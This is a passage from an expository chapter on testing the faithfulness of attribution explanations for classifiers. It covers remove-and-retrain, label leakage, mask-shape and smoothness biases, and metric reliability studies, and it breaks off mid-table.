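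Decisions already made are harder to explain, because a lender who has turned down an applicant must give the reasons for the original classifier's decision, and retraining the classifier might change them. The lender can still test the original classifier with several replacements, including values from real applicants. If a stated reason passes with only one replacement, its score may depend more on that replacement than on the applicant's data.

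## Retraining on masked data, and masks that reveal the label

Fine-tuning on random masks exposes a classifier to masked inputs in general. A test that takes more compute trains new classifiers from scratch on inputs with the exact masks that an explanation method produces, so these inputs are no longer off-distribution. If the method identifies the features that matter, a classifier trained without them should do badly. However, the new classifier may rely on different features from the original, and it can learn to predict the class from the pattern of masked pixels.

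### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and named it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It compares attribution methods over a whole dataset:

1. Train a classifier, and use the attribution method to score every pixel of every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10 percent of pixels with the average colour.
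3. Train a new network of the same design, from random initial weights, on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels removed.

The method scores better when accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each modified dataset because accuracy varies a little between training runs. They tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets, and also ran a version that keeps the top pixels and removes the rest. In total, they used 540 modified datasets and trained about 2,700 networks.

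An experiment with random masks illustrates the case for retraining. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent when a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, but a ResNet-50 retrained on photographs masked this way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

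The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. "Gradient" is the saliency method from the previous section, and guided backpropagation is a variant that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute the gradients for 15 copies of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

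| Pixels ranked by | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 | 53.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than random at nearly every level of removal. Hooker and colleagues say every level, but guided backpropagation slightly beat random at 10 percent on all three datasets. The basic methods did poorly partly because ROAR ranks pixels by signed score, which puts a pixel with a strongly negative score last even though the network may depend on it heavily. After Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

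Squaring alone can't explain the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues left the cause to future work, but noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

The last column is odd because we would expect a good ranking to do well in both tests. Removing VarGrad's top pixels did the most damage, yet those pixels were the least useful to keep. Guided backpropagation had the opposite result. Hooker and colleagues concluded that keeping pixels is an easier task that separates the methods poorly, but the shape of the masks may be a better explanation.

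### A retrained network is a different classifier

ROAR measures how much information about the class is left in the data after the pixels highlighted by an explanation are removed. This can differ from how much the original classifier relied on those pixels. The wolf-and-husky classifier relied on snow, so a faithful explanation highlights the snow. If we mask the snow in every photograph and retrain, the new network can learn what wolves look like and may be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the faithful explanation a bad score.

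A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, made this objection in the published comments, asking whether ROAR would penalise a correct explanation of a network that relies only on planted marks in the corners of its images. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence, because the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may contain the same information. Testing several levels of removal helps to tell these apart, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

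Their own check on artificial data shows how far the two questions can diverge. Each data point has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label is 1 when $z > 0$. The numbers $z$ and $\eta$ and the small noise $\epsilon$ are random for each data point, while $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only the first four features contain any trace of $z$. Hooker and colleagues therefore treat a ranking that puts the other twelve first as the worst possible one. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly ruined the accuracy of a linear classifier. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone. They take this as evidence that only ROAR recognises the bad ranking.

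But the original linear classifier uses those twelve features. The shared noise $\eta$ is about ten times as large as the signal in the first four features, and the other twelve help the classifier estimate that noise and subtract it. With least squares, the fitted weights are roughly proportional to $a - d\,(d \cdot a)/(d \cdot d)$, which is nonzero for the last twelve features. A retrained classifier can cancel the noise by comparing the first four features with each other, so it no longer needs the rest. The ranking is therefore not the worst possible description of this classifier, even though it is the worst possible description of where the information lies in the data.

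### Recursive ROAR

Redundancy is a particular problem for text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier may rely on *great* and hardly use *liked*. A faithful explanation then ranks *great* first and may rank *liked* below *movie*. After ROAR masks *great* and *movie*, the retrained classifier can still predict the label from *liked*.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) proposes a remedy called Recursive ROAR. It masks the top 10 percent of tokens, retrains the classifier, and computes new scores from the retrained classifier before masking the next 10 percent. Once *great* is masked, the new classifier has to rely on *liked*, so a faithful method should then give *liked* the highest score.

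They tried both versions on the artificial data above, using the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR matched the result of removing the four informative features first. Ordinary ROAR gave the weights a worse score, although they are probably the most direct explanation of a linear model.

To summarise a whole curve in one number, let $b(r)$ be the classifier's performance after random masking of a share $r$ of the tokens, and $p(r)$ its performance after masking the same share in the method's order. The score is

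$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - p(r)\bigr)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \bigl(b(r) - b(1)\bigr)\,dr}.$$

A method no better than random gets 0, and a method whose first few tokens destroy all performance gets close to 100 percent. A negative score means the method did worse than random. These are some of the results, in percent, for RoBERTa and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word:

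| Dataset | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Short film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |

No method did best for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients did worse than random for the LSTM on sentence pairs but had the best score for RoBERTa on the same data. It also takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues consider the extra computation rarely worthwhile. The recursion matters most for the diabetes records, which are over 2,000 tokens long and contain a lot of repetition. The gradient method did better than random on them only with recursion.

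Recursion deals with redundancy, but it moves the test even further from the original classifier, because every round after the first computes explanations for a new classifier. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a type of model rather than one trained instance. Their results could be a reason to choose a certain explanation method for RoBERTa on sentence pairs, but a lender can't use them to check whether the explanation of one particular refusal is right.

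### Masks that reveal the label

Suppose every photograph in a dataset of birds and dogs has the same blank sky in its two top corners. An explainer keeps only the top left corner of each bird photograph and only the top right corner of each dog photograph, and covers the rest in grey. The visible pixels are identical for both classes, but a network trained on these images will still reach 100 percent accuracy because the position of the visible corner reveals the label, a problem known as label leakage.

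Leakage has opposite effects on tests that keep the selected pixels and tests that remove them. When the retrained network receives only the selected pixels, high accuracy counts in the explainer's favour, so the useless corner explanation gets a perfect score. In ROAR, which removes the selected pixels, high accuracy counts against the explainer. If the selection is a bird in the middle of the picture, removing it leaves a bird-shaped hole. The new network may recognise the bird from the shape of the hole, which would give a good explanation a bad score.

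Guided backpropagation's results in the ROAR table would fit this account, since accuracy stayed above the random level both when its top pixels were removed and when only those pixels were kept.

Madsen and colleagues describe a less obvious way that text can leak the label, which arises because benchmarks often compute explanations for the true class. In negative reviews, an explanation method marks *bad* as important, so the test masks it. In positive reviews, such as "not bad at all", *bad* is no evidence for the class, so it stays. The retrained classifier can then learn that *bad* indicates a positive review. Accuracy may rise as the test masks more words, as it did slightly for RoBERTa on one set of artificial questions once 60 percent of the tokens were masked. Recursion can help, because the next round may mark *bad* as important in the positive reviews too, but this isn't guaranteed.

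Explaining the predicted class would avoid giving the explainer the true label, but the score would then depend on how often the classifier makes mistakes, because removing the evidence for a wrong prediction could improve accuracy.

### Separating mask shape from pixel values

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a retraining score comes from the mask itself in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They use mutual information, written $I(A; C)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about the class $C$. Higher mutual information between images and classes nearly always allows higher accuracy. Let $M$ be the mask and $x'$ the image after the gaps have new values. Then

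$$\underbrace{I(x'; C)}_{\text{test result}} = \underbrace{I(x'; C \mid M)}_{\text{pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(M; C)}_{\text{mask shape}} - \underbrace{I(M; C \mid x')}_{\text{hidden part}} .$$

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class. The third is the information the mask adds about the class once the filled image is known, so it is large when the filling hides the mask well.

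In the corner example with equally many birds and dogs, the label carries 1 bit of information. The pixel values contribute 0 bits and the mask shape contributes 1. A grey filling leaves the mask visible, so the hidden part is 0 and the result is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling is so good that nobody can locate the mask, the hidden part is 1 bit, the result is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits, and accuracy falls to 50 percent, as it should.

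Rong and colleagues measured the mask term on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 on the black-and-white masks alone, with no pixel values. For one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the full images. A mask can reveal the class simply by following the outline of an object such as a ship. A second network, trained to tell replaced pixels from original ones, made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a fixed colour. The hidden part was therefore close to zero, and nearly everything the masks revealed could affect the score.

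Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

Some neighbours may be missing too, so the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could detect the replaced pixels from the fact that they exactly equal the average of their neighbours. A generative network hid the masks even better, but it took a lot of computation to train and sometimes added patterns that weren't in the original image.

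Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important removed first, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important removed first, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
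| Retrained against original network, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained against original network, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When masked pixels were filled with a fixed colour, one smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked worst of four related methods if the most important pixels were masked first, and best if the least important were masked first. Leakage would have this effect. With the new filling, the smoothed version ranked best in both orders.

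Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now made little difference to the rankings. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. It also runs on the original classifier, which avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network.

ROAD doesn't remove the off-distribution problem, though. Even with the new filling, removing the half of the pixels that one attribution method ranked highest left the original network with 46 percent accuracy and a retrained one with 68 percent. The benefit was also less clear on Food-101, a set of larger photographs. The rankings with and without retraining still agreed well there, but when the network wasn't retrained, as in ROAD, the new filling slightly reduced the agreement between the two removal orders. The Food-101 scores were often very close, so the rankings were probably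 unstable.

### Explainers that learn to encode the answer

*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves a limit on how much an explainer can leak the label if it uses only the input. The features it selects cannot predict the class better on average than the full input does, because processing an input can't add information about its class. An explainer that computes scores for a given class can exceed this limit. Suppose some blurred photographs allow at most 80 percent accuracy. An explainer that has only the photograph can't raise a retrained network above 80 percent, but one that knows the true class can bring it to 100 percent by showing the left corner for one class and the right corner for the other.

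That still allows a misleading explanation. The second explainer can predict the class from the whole photograph and encode its prediction in the choice of corner. The retrained network is then as accurate as the full photograph allows, even though the visible pixels themselves contain no information about the class.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that explainers can learn on their own to encode the label in their choice of features. L2X and a similar method, INVASE, train two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and picks features, and a predictor receives only those features and predicts the class. Training rewards both networks for correct predictions, so the selector can learn to classify the input and pick features that indicate the class, while the predictor learns to infer the class from which features were picked.

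When Jethani and colleagues allowed L2X to select a single pixel from each 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, the predictor was right 96.0 percent of the time. No single pixel contains enough information to tell ten digits apart, but the choice of pixel can encode the digit, and ten of the 784 pixels would be enough for such a code. They prove that this is the best solution for such methods if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and each extra selected feature is penalized. The optimal selector then picks at most one feature.

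ROAR-style retraining wouldn't expose the problem, because the new network would train on the same selections and could learn the same code. Post-hoc accuracy uses the original classifier, which never learned the code, but that classifier then has to deal with unfamiliar inputs. Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q(y \mid x_r)\bigr],$$

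where $q$ is the evaluator's predicted probability and $r$ is a random mask that keeps each feature with probability one half. A coin flip decides whether each feature stays, so the pattern of the mask contains no information about the class and there is no code to learn. With ideal training, the evaluator predicts as well as possible from the values of any subset. We can then give it an explainer's selections and see how often it gets the class right.

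| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

These results are for the handwritten digits. L2X's 11.4 percent is about what always guessing the same digit would give. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own explainer, whose predictor trains on random masks so that it can't learn a code. BASE-X is a control that works similarly but trains its two networks together. The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. The size of the gap is less certain, because each explainer had its own setting for how strongly to limit the number of pixels, and selecting more pixels makes the evaluator's task easier.

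On chest X-rays, L2X's own predictor detected an enlarged heart with 75.0 percent accuracy, and the evaluator with 54.0 percent. About half the X-rays showed the condition, so the evaluator did little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and L2X's was 3.57. These rankings show that REAL-X's selections are plausible, in that they make medical sense.

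EVAL-X also has limitations. A random mask on one of these digits leaves about 392 pixels visible, and almost never fewer than 340, so a selection of one pixel, or even fifty, is unlike anything in the evaluator's training. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to separate models trained for each subset of features, but that check is only practical when there are few subsets. The evaluator also learns from the true labels in these experiments, so a good score shows that the selected values predict the class in the data. Testing an explanation of a particular classifier would require training the evaluator on that classifier's outputs instead.

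### When the selected features are relevant too

The corner code is easy to recognise as cheating because the visible pixels are worthless. A selection can also encode information while showing features that do matter, which is harder to spot. Suppose a lender judges employees by their income and self-employed applicants by their years in business. An explainer that shows only income for employees and only years in business for the self-employed never shows which group an applicant belongs to, although every decision depends on it. The predictor can infer the group from which feature is visible.

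Jethani and colleagues call employment status in such a case a control flow feature, and prove that the ideal solution for jointly trained explainers leaves it out. On three artificial datasets with one such feature, L2X selected it for 24 to 62 percent of inputs, INVASE for 38 to 47 percent, and REAL-X for all of them.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition that includes both kinds of case in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They start from the observation that some explanations predict the class better than the values they show should allow, and they identify the extra predictive power through conditional dependence. In the notation used here, an explanation encodes if

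$$\Pr(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the explainer chose } S) \neq \Pr(y \mid x_S).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the class given only the visible values. The left-hand side is the probability given both those values and the fact that the explainer chose to show only these features. The two sides are equal if that choice gives no further information about the class.

In the corner example, the right-hand side is 50 percent and the left-hand side is 100 percent. In the loan example, suppose the visible income is $60,000 and 70 percent of all applicants with that income, including the self-employed, get the loan. The right-hand side is then 70 percent. If the explainer shows income only for employees, and the lender approves every employee who earns that much, the left-hand side is 100 percent, so the explanation encodes even though income is a relevant feature.

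The definition is useful because it doesn't depend on how the explainer works or on whether anyone trained it to encode. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations that a language model generated. However, the two probabilities are hard to estimate because any particular selection may occur only a few times in a dataset.

### Why smoother masks get better scores

A mask's shape can affect a removal score even when the mask reveals nothing about the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) argue this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, starting with an example that has only two bits.

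Each input consists of two independent coin flips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the class is $x_1$. An attribution map gives one bit a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. Which bit gets the higher score depends on the classifier and the explanation method, and each case is equally likely. ROAR removes the higher-scoring half of the input, which is one bit. A retrained classifier can reach only 50 percent accuracy if $x_1$ is removed, but 100 percent if $x_2$ is removed, because it can still read the class from $x_1$. The best possible accuracy over both cases is therefore 75 percent.

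We can now replace both scores with their sum, which is always 3, and subtract a tiny amount from the second. The new map always ranks $x_1$ first, so it contains no information about the classifier. But its ROAR score is better, because ROAR now always removes $x_1$ and the best possible accuracy falls to 50 percent. The new map would get the same better score even if the classifier relied on $x_2$, in which case the map would be wrong.

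This proves only that such a case can exist. The altered map does well because it happens to favour the bit that determines the class, and a version that always ranked $x_2$ first would have raised the accuracy to 100 percent. To see whether something similar happens with photographs, Song and colleagues compared two masks that have nothing to do with any classifier. One removes random single pixels, and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species, with these accuracies in percent:

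| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| Random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

The two masks are equally uninformative about the classifier, so the 43-point gap at 50 percent must come from their shape. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so a network can recover most of what a scattered mask removes, but not the middle of a large masked rectangle. An attribution method that produces compact masks will therefore beat randomly scattered pixels even if it places those masks arbitrarily.

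Song and colleagues then smoothed attribution maps before running the tests, using either a slight Gaussian blur or a filter that replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. Three datasets, nine maps (including baselines) and three levels of removal gave 81 comparisons for each filter on each test. Blurring lowered the average accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 comparisons with ROAR and 78 with ROAD. The other filter did so in 74 with ROAR and 76 with ROAD. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons share data and methods, so the counts show a consistent direction more than a large effect.

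The filters use nothing except the map itself. They have no access to the classifier, the image or the label. If $Z$ stands for the classifier and the explanation method, $A$ for the original map and $\tilde{A}$ for the smoothed one, then for any given image $x$

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid x) \leq I(Z; A \mid x).$$

Smoothing can't add information about the classifier, so a better score after smoothing is not by itself evidence of a more informative explanation.

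Blurring a noisy map could make its ranking more accurate by averaging out the noise, even though the total information falls, so the inequality doesn't show that the smoothed maps are worse, either. But the random rectangles contained no information that averaging out noise could uncover, and they still scored far better than random pixels. The unsmoothed maps followed the same pattern. Song and colleagues measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values and is low for smooth masks. Differences in total variation accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

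Grad-CAM was an exception, as smoothing had no clear effect on its scores. Grad-CAM computes its maps at a coarse resolution, so they are already smooth and the filters hardly change them.

ROAD has the same preference because its filling hides the mask but can't restore what was in a large hole. The filling may even strengthen the preference, since averaging the neighbours estimates an isolated missing pixel very well but the centre of a missing bird poorly.

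These results make the ROAR table harder to interpret. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, but Hooker and colleagues compared them only with random pixels, not random blocks, so we can't tell how much of their lead came from choosing the right location. The shape of the selected region would also explain why VarGrad did well when its top pixels were removed and badly when only they were kept. A compact block shows less of the photograph than the same number of scattered pixels, so removing it does more damage and keeping only the block helps less.

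Song and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid ranking methods by ROAR or ROAD scores alone, and that they report the total variation of the maps alongside the scores. One of the NeurIPS reviewers had already suspected in 2019 that ROAR might favour coarse or fine maps, and suggested cutting every method's selection into patches of the same size. Another option is to compare each mask with a copy moved to a random place in the image, which keeps the shape the same.

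## Testing the metrics themselves

By testing the retraining score itself, researchers discovered that a smoother map can earn a better score without containing anything new about the classifier. When testing other scores, it helps to distinguish reliability from validity, as psychologists do with their own tests. A score is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that a test must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability isn't enough. For example, grading explanations by the size of their image files would be perfectly reliable, but it wouldn't measure how good the explanations are.

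Nobody has correct explanations for ordinary networks, so researchers can't test the validity of faithfulness scores directly. They have instead checked whether different scores agree, whether each one is consistent, and whether it gives correct results on artificial cases where the answer is known.

### Scores that disagree about the same explanations

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of explaining segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. They found that the best method on one faithfulness test was the worst on another. For one object per image, they measured the model's average confidence within the object's outline. For deletion, they masked the 20% of the object's pixels that an explanation scored highest. For insertion, they started from a blank image and restored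 the same pixels.

Region intervention scores each square of a grid by how far confidence falls when that square is masked. It did best on deletion, where confidence fell by 45 percent on one dataset and 52 percent on the other, compared with 22 and 29 percent for a method that multiplies gradients by the network's internal activity. On insertion, it came last on both datasets, with gains of 0.10 and 0.03. Gradient pooling, which produces broader maps, came first on insertion, with gains of 0.28 and 0.12.

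All the selections were the same size, so size can't explain the reversal. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the insertion test is biased toward broad maps, and they treat it as a secondary diagnostic. But the deletion test is also biased toward region intervention, because that method builds its map with nearly the same operation that the test uses to score it.

The same conflict appears in ordinary image classification. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. The table shows five of them. RISE masks the photograph with thousands of random smooth patterns and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the class probability is high.

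| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 |

Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between insertion performance and deletion performance is about −0.62. Methods with coarse maps generally did better on insertion, and methods that pick out scattered pixels did better on deletion.

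Vandersmissen and Oramas also compared scores across images for one method at a time. When a method did well on insertion for an image, it tended to do badly on deletion for the same image, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.72. They conclude that the two tests imply opposite definitions of a good explanation. The correlations may have a simpler cause. If the network gives a photograph's class a very high probability, that probability stays high through most of the masking, which raises both areas. This improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score, whatever the explanation. The reversal between methods is better evidence of a real conflict, because every method explained the same photographs.

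Metrics agree more on tabular data, but not closely. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation method's attribution scores into a predictor and measures how well it matches the classifier's output on new data. The paper compares the resulting rankings with those from five older metrics, two of which are meant to measure faithfulness. Faithfulness correlation masks random groups of features and checks whether the output falls more when the group's total attribution is higher. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change predicted by the attribution scores and the actual change.

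The new score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with faithfulness correlation when all the experiments were pooled. Within a single combination of dataset, model and data split, the average rank correlation was 0.45 with faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with infidelity. These lower figures matter more to someone choosing an explanation method, who is normally choosing for one model and one dataset. The pooled figure also reflects agreement about which models are easy to explain.

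The same paper adds a check on how well any additive explanation could do. This would be useful for the six-region bird classifier, because no set of six added weights can reproduce its output. A map's poor score might reflect the limits of maps in general, in which case searching for a better map would be a waste of time.

### Whether a score is consistent

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed MetaQuantus, a procedure for testing explanation metrics when the correct explanations are unknown. It adds random noise to the input or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted class, the metric's scores should barely change and should rank explanation methods in the same order. If the noise is strong enough to change the class, the scores should get clearly worse. MetaQuantus averages four measures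 of this behaviour into one number between 0 and 1.

On ImageNet, pixel flipping, which masks pixels in ranked order, averaged 0.70, and faithfulness correlation averaged 0.48. The individual measures are more informative than these averages. With weak noise, about 71 percent of explanation methods kept their rank under pixel flipping, but only 33 to 34 percent did under faithfulness correlation. The experiment ranked three methods, so random shuffling would leave a third of them in place on average. The rankings from faithfulness correlation were therefore no more stable than chance in this set-up.

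Every method kept its rank when scored by entropy, although entropy measures compactness and not whether a map is correct. Entropy also scored higher overall (0.56) than faithfulness correlation. Hedström and colleagues say that their procedure tests reliability and can't establish validity.

The strong-noise half of the procedure is harder to justify, because the explanation method runs again on the altered input or network. The new explanation can still accurately describe a damaged network, so there may be no reason to expect a perfect faithfulness score to fall.

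An earlier study looked at consistency across images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used a network with 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all 10,000 test images. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the network at all. For each image, a score ranks the methods from best to worst. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings agree:

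$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The highest alpha was 0.48, for removing the most important pixels first and replacing them with the average colour. Using random colours instead lowered it to 0.22. Leaving out the edge detector lowered the 0.48 to 0.37, so part of the agreement was only about where to rank the edge detector, which ignores the network. A test that masks one pixel at a time had an alpha of 0.04 without the edge detector.

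A low alpha means that the methods' average results are a poor guide to which one will best explain the next image. It doesn't prove that the score is bad, because one method may really explain frogs better while another explains ships better, and a perfect score would then rank the methods differently for different images.

A more serious problem is that the edge detector was one of the two best methods, ahead of SHAP, when Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information that the network uses. The metric can't be measuring only faithfulness, because the edge detector makes its map without using the network.

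More recent work still finds these inconsistencies. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that popular scores, including ROAD, give different results across models, datasets and even stages of training. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) again finds that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on the replacement value.

### Cases with a planted answer

Researchers can also build a dataset or model in which they know which features matter. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 computer-generated pictures of birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the pictures are computer-generated, the program can leave out a wing and draw the background behind it, so the removal doesn't leave a grey hole.

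The training set includes birds with missing parts, so these pictures are not off-distribution. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to give those species equal probability. This avoids the main objection to masking tests, but only for networks trained on these pictures.

Hesse and colleagues know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species. A network that gets the species right must use at least one of these sets, so they check how much of such a set the explanation includes. They also remove each part separately and compare the effect on the network with the score the explanation gives that part. Across 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, the explanations were generally better at finding important parts than at measuring how important each one was. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another.

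The second check doesn't quite have a planted answer, because it treats the effect of removing one part as that part's true importance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts correspond to species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. Removing just one part may then have little effect, as with the head in the six-region photograph.

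Planting an answer in the data also doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. Hedström and colleagues point out that even a dataset with known relevant features may not reveal how the model decides. In Ribeiro and colleagues' training photographs, wolves always appeared with snow, so anyone who had planted the wolf as the answer would have marked the correct explanation, the snow, as wrong.

It is safer to test metrics on a model built so that the correct attributions are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) adapts unit tests from software development for this purpose, because the correct attributions for ordinary models are unknown. The six-region bird classifier is a very small example, and testing on it revealed a fault in one score. The combined insertion and deletion areas gave a better score to an order that wrongly ranked the tail below two regions the classifier ignores.

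Test cases with known answers leave out the complexity that makes explanations necessary. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images with known answers, but this restricted them to very simple models, and the results didn't predict what happened with more complex ones. Tests on simple models can prove that a metric is faulty, but a metric that passes them may still fail on a large network with thousands of partly redundant features.

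### Equal sizes and two kinds of control

Some disagreements between studies come from unfair comparisons, such as testing selections of different sizes for sufficiency. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer phrases. This comparison had the same problem, because the top phrase pair contains many more words than the top token.

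Their rule is to count the different tokens in the top $k$ phrase pairs for each input, then take as many of the other explanations as needed to reach the same count. If the top two phrase pairs contain seven different tokens, the token method gets its top seven tokens. The control is a random selection matched to the average count. Matching it to each input's count would be better, because texts differ in length.

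Sun and colleagues made 12 comparisons, using two datasets, two models and three attribution techniques. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in 7 and token pairs in the other 5. Phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in 7. But on a fact-checking dataset, both kinds of pairs did little or no better on sufficiency than the control, random tokens, so even the best pairs may not have been very useful there.

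Random pixels are too weak a control for images, because compact masks beat them in removal tests even when the masks are placed arbitrarily. Insertion tests have a similar bias. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred SmoothGrad's maps, the area under the insertion curve rose from 0.387 to 0.565, although blurring uses no information about the network.

A second control should therefore be as smooth as the map being tested but not depend on the image or the network. One way to make it is to blur random noise to about the same smoothness, then keep the highest values until they cover the same area as the map. Suppose a method has an insertion area of 0.60, random pixels have 0.40 and smooth random masks have 0.55. The method's lead over random pixels is 0.20, but smoothness alone could account for 0.15 of that. A blob in the centre of the image is also worth trying, since photographers tend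 to put the subject there.

### Seeds and spread in a small study

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) reports a small test on a model that forecasts grocery sales for 174,685 series, each following one product in one shop. The model predicts an amount instead of a class, so the deletion test measures how fast the forecast changes as the most important inputs are masked, and the insertion test measures how fast it returns to its original value as they are restored. Kechyn drew 30 series at random, without favouring products that sell well, and compared each result with masking in random order.

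| | Deletion | Insertion |
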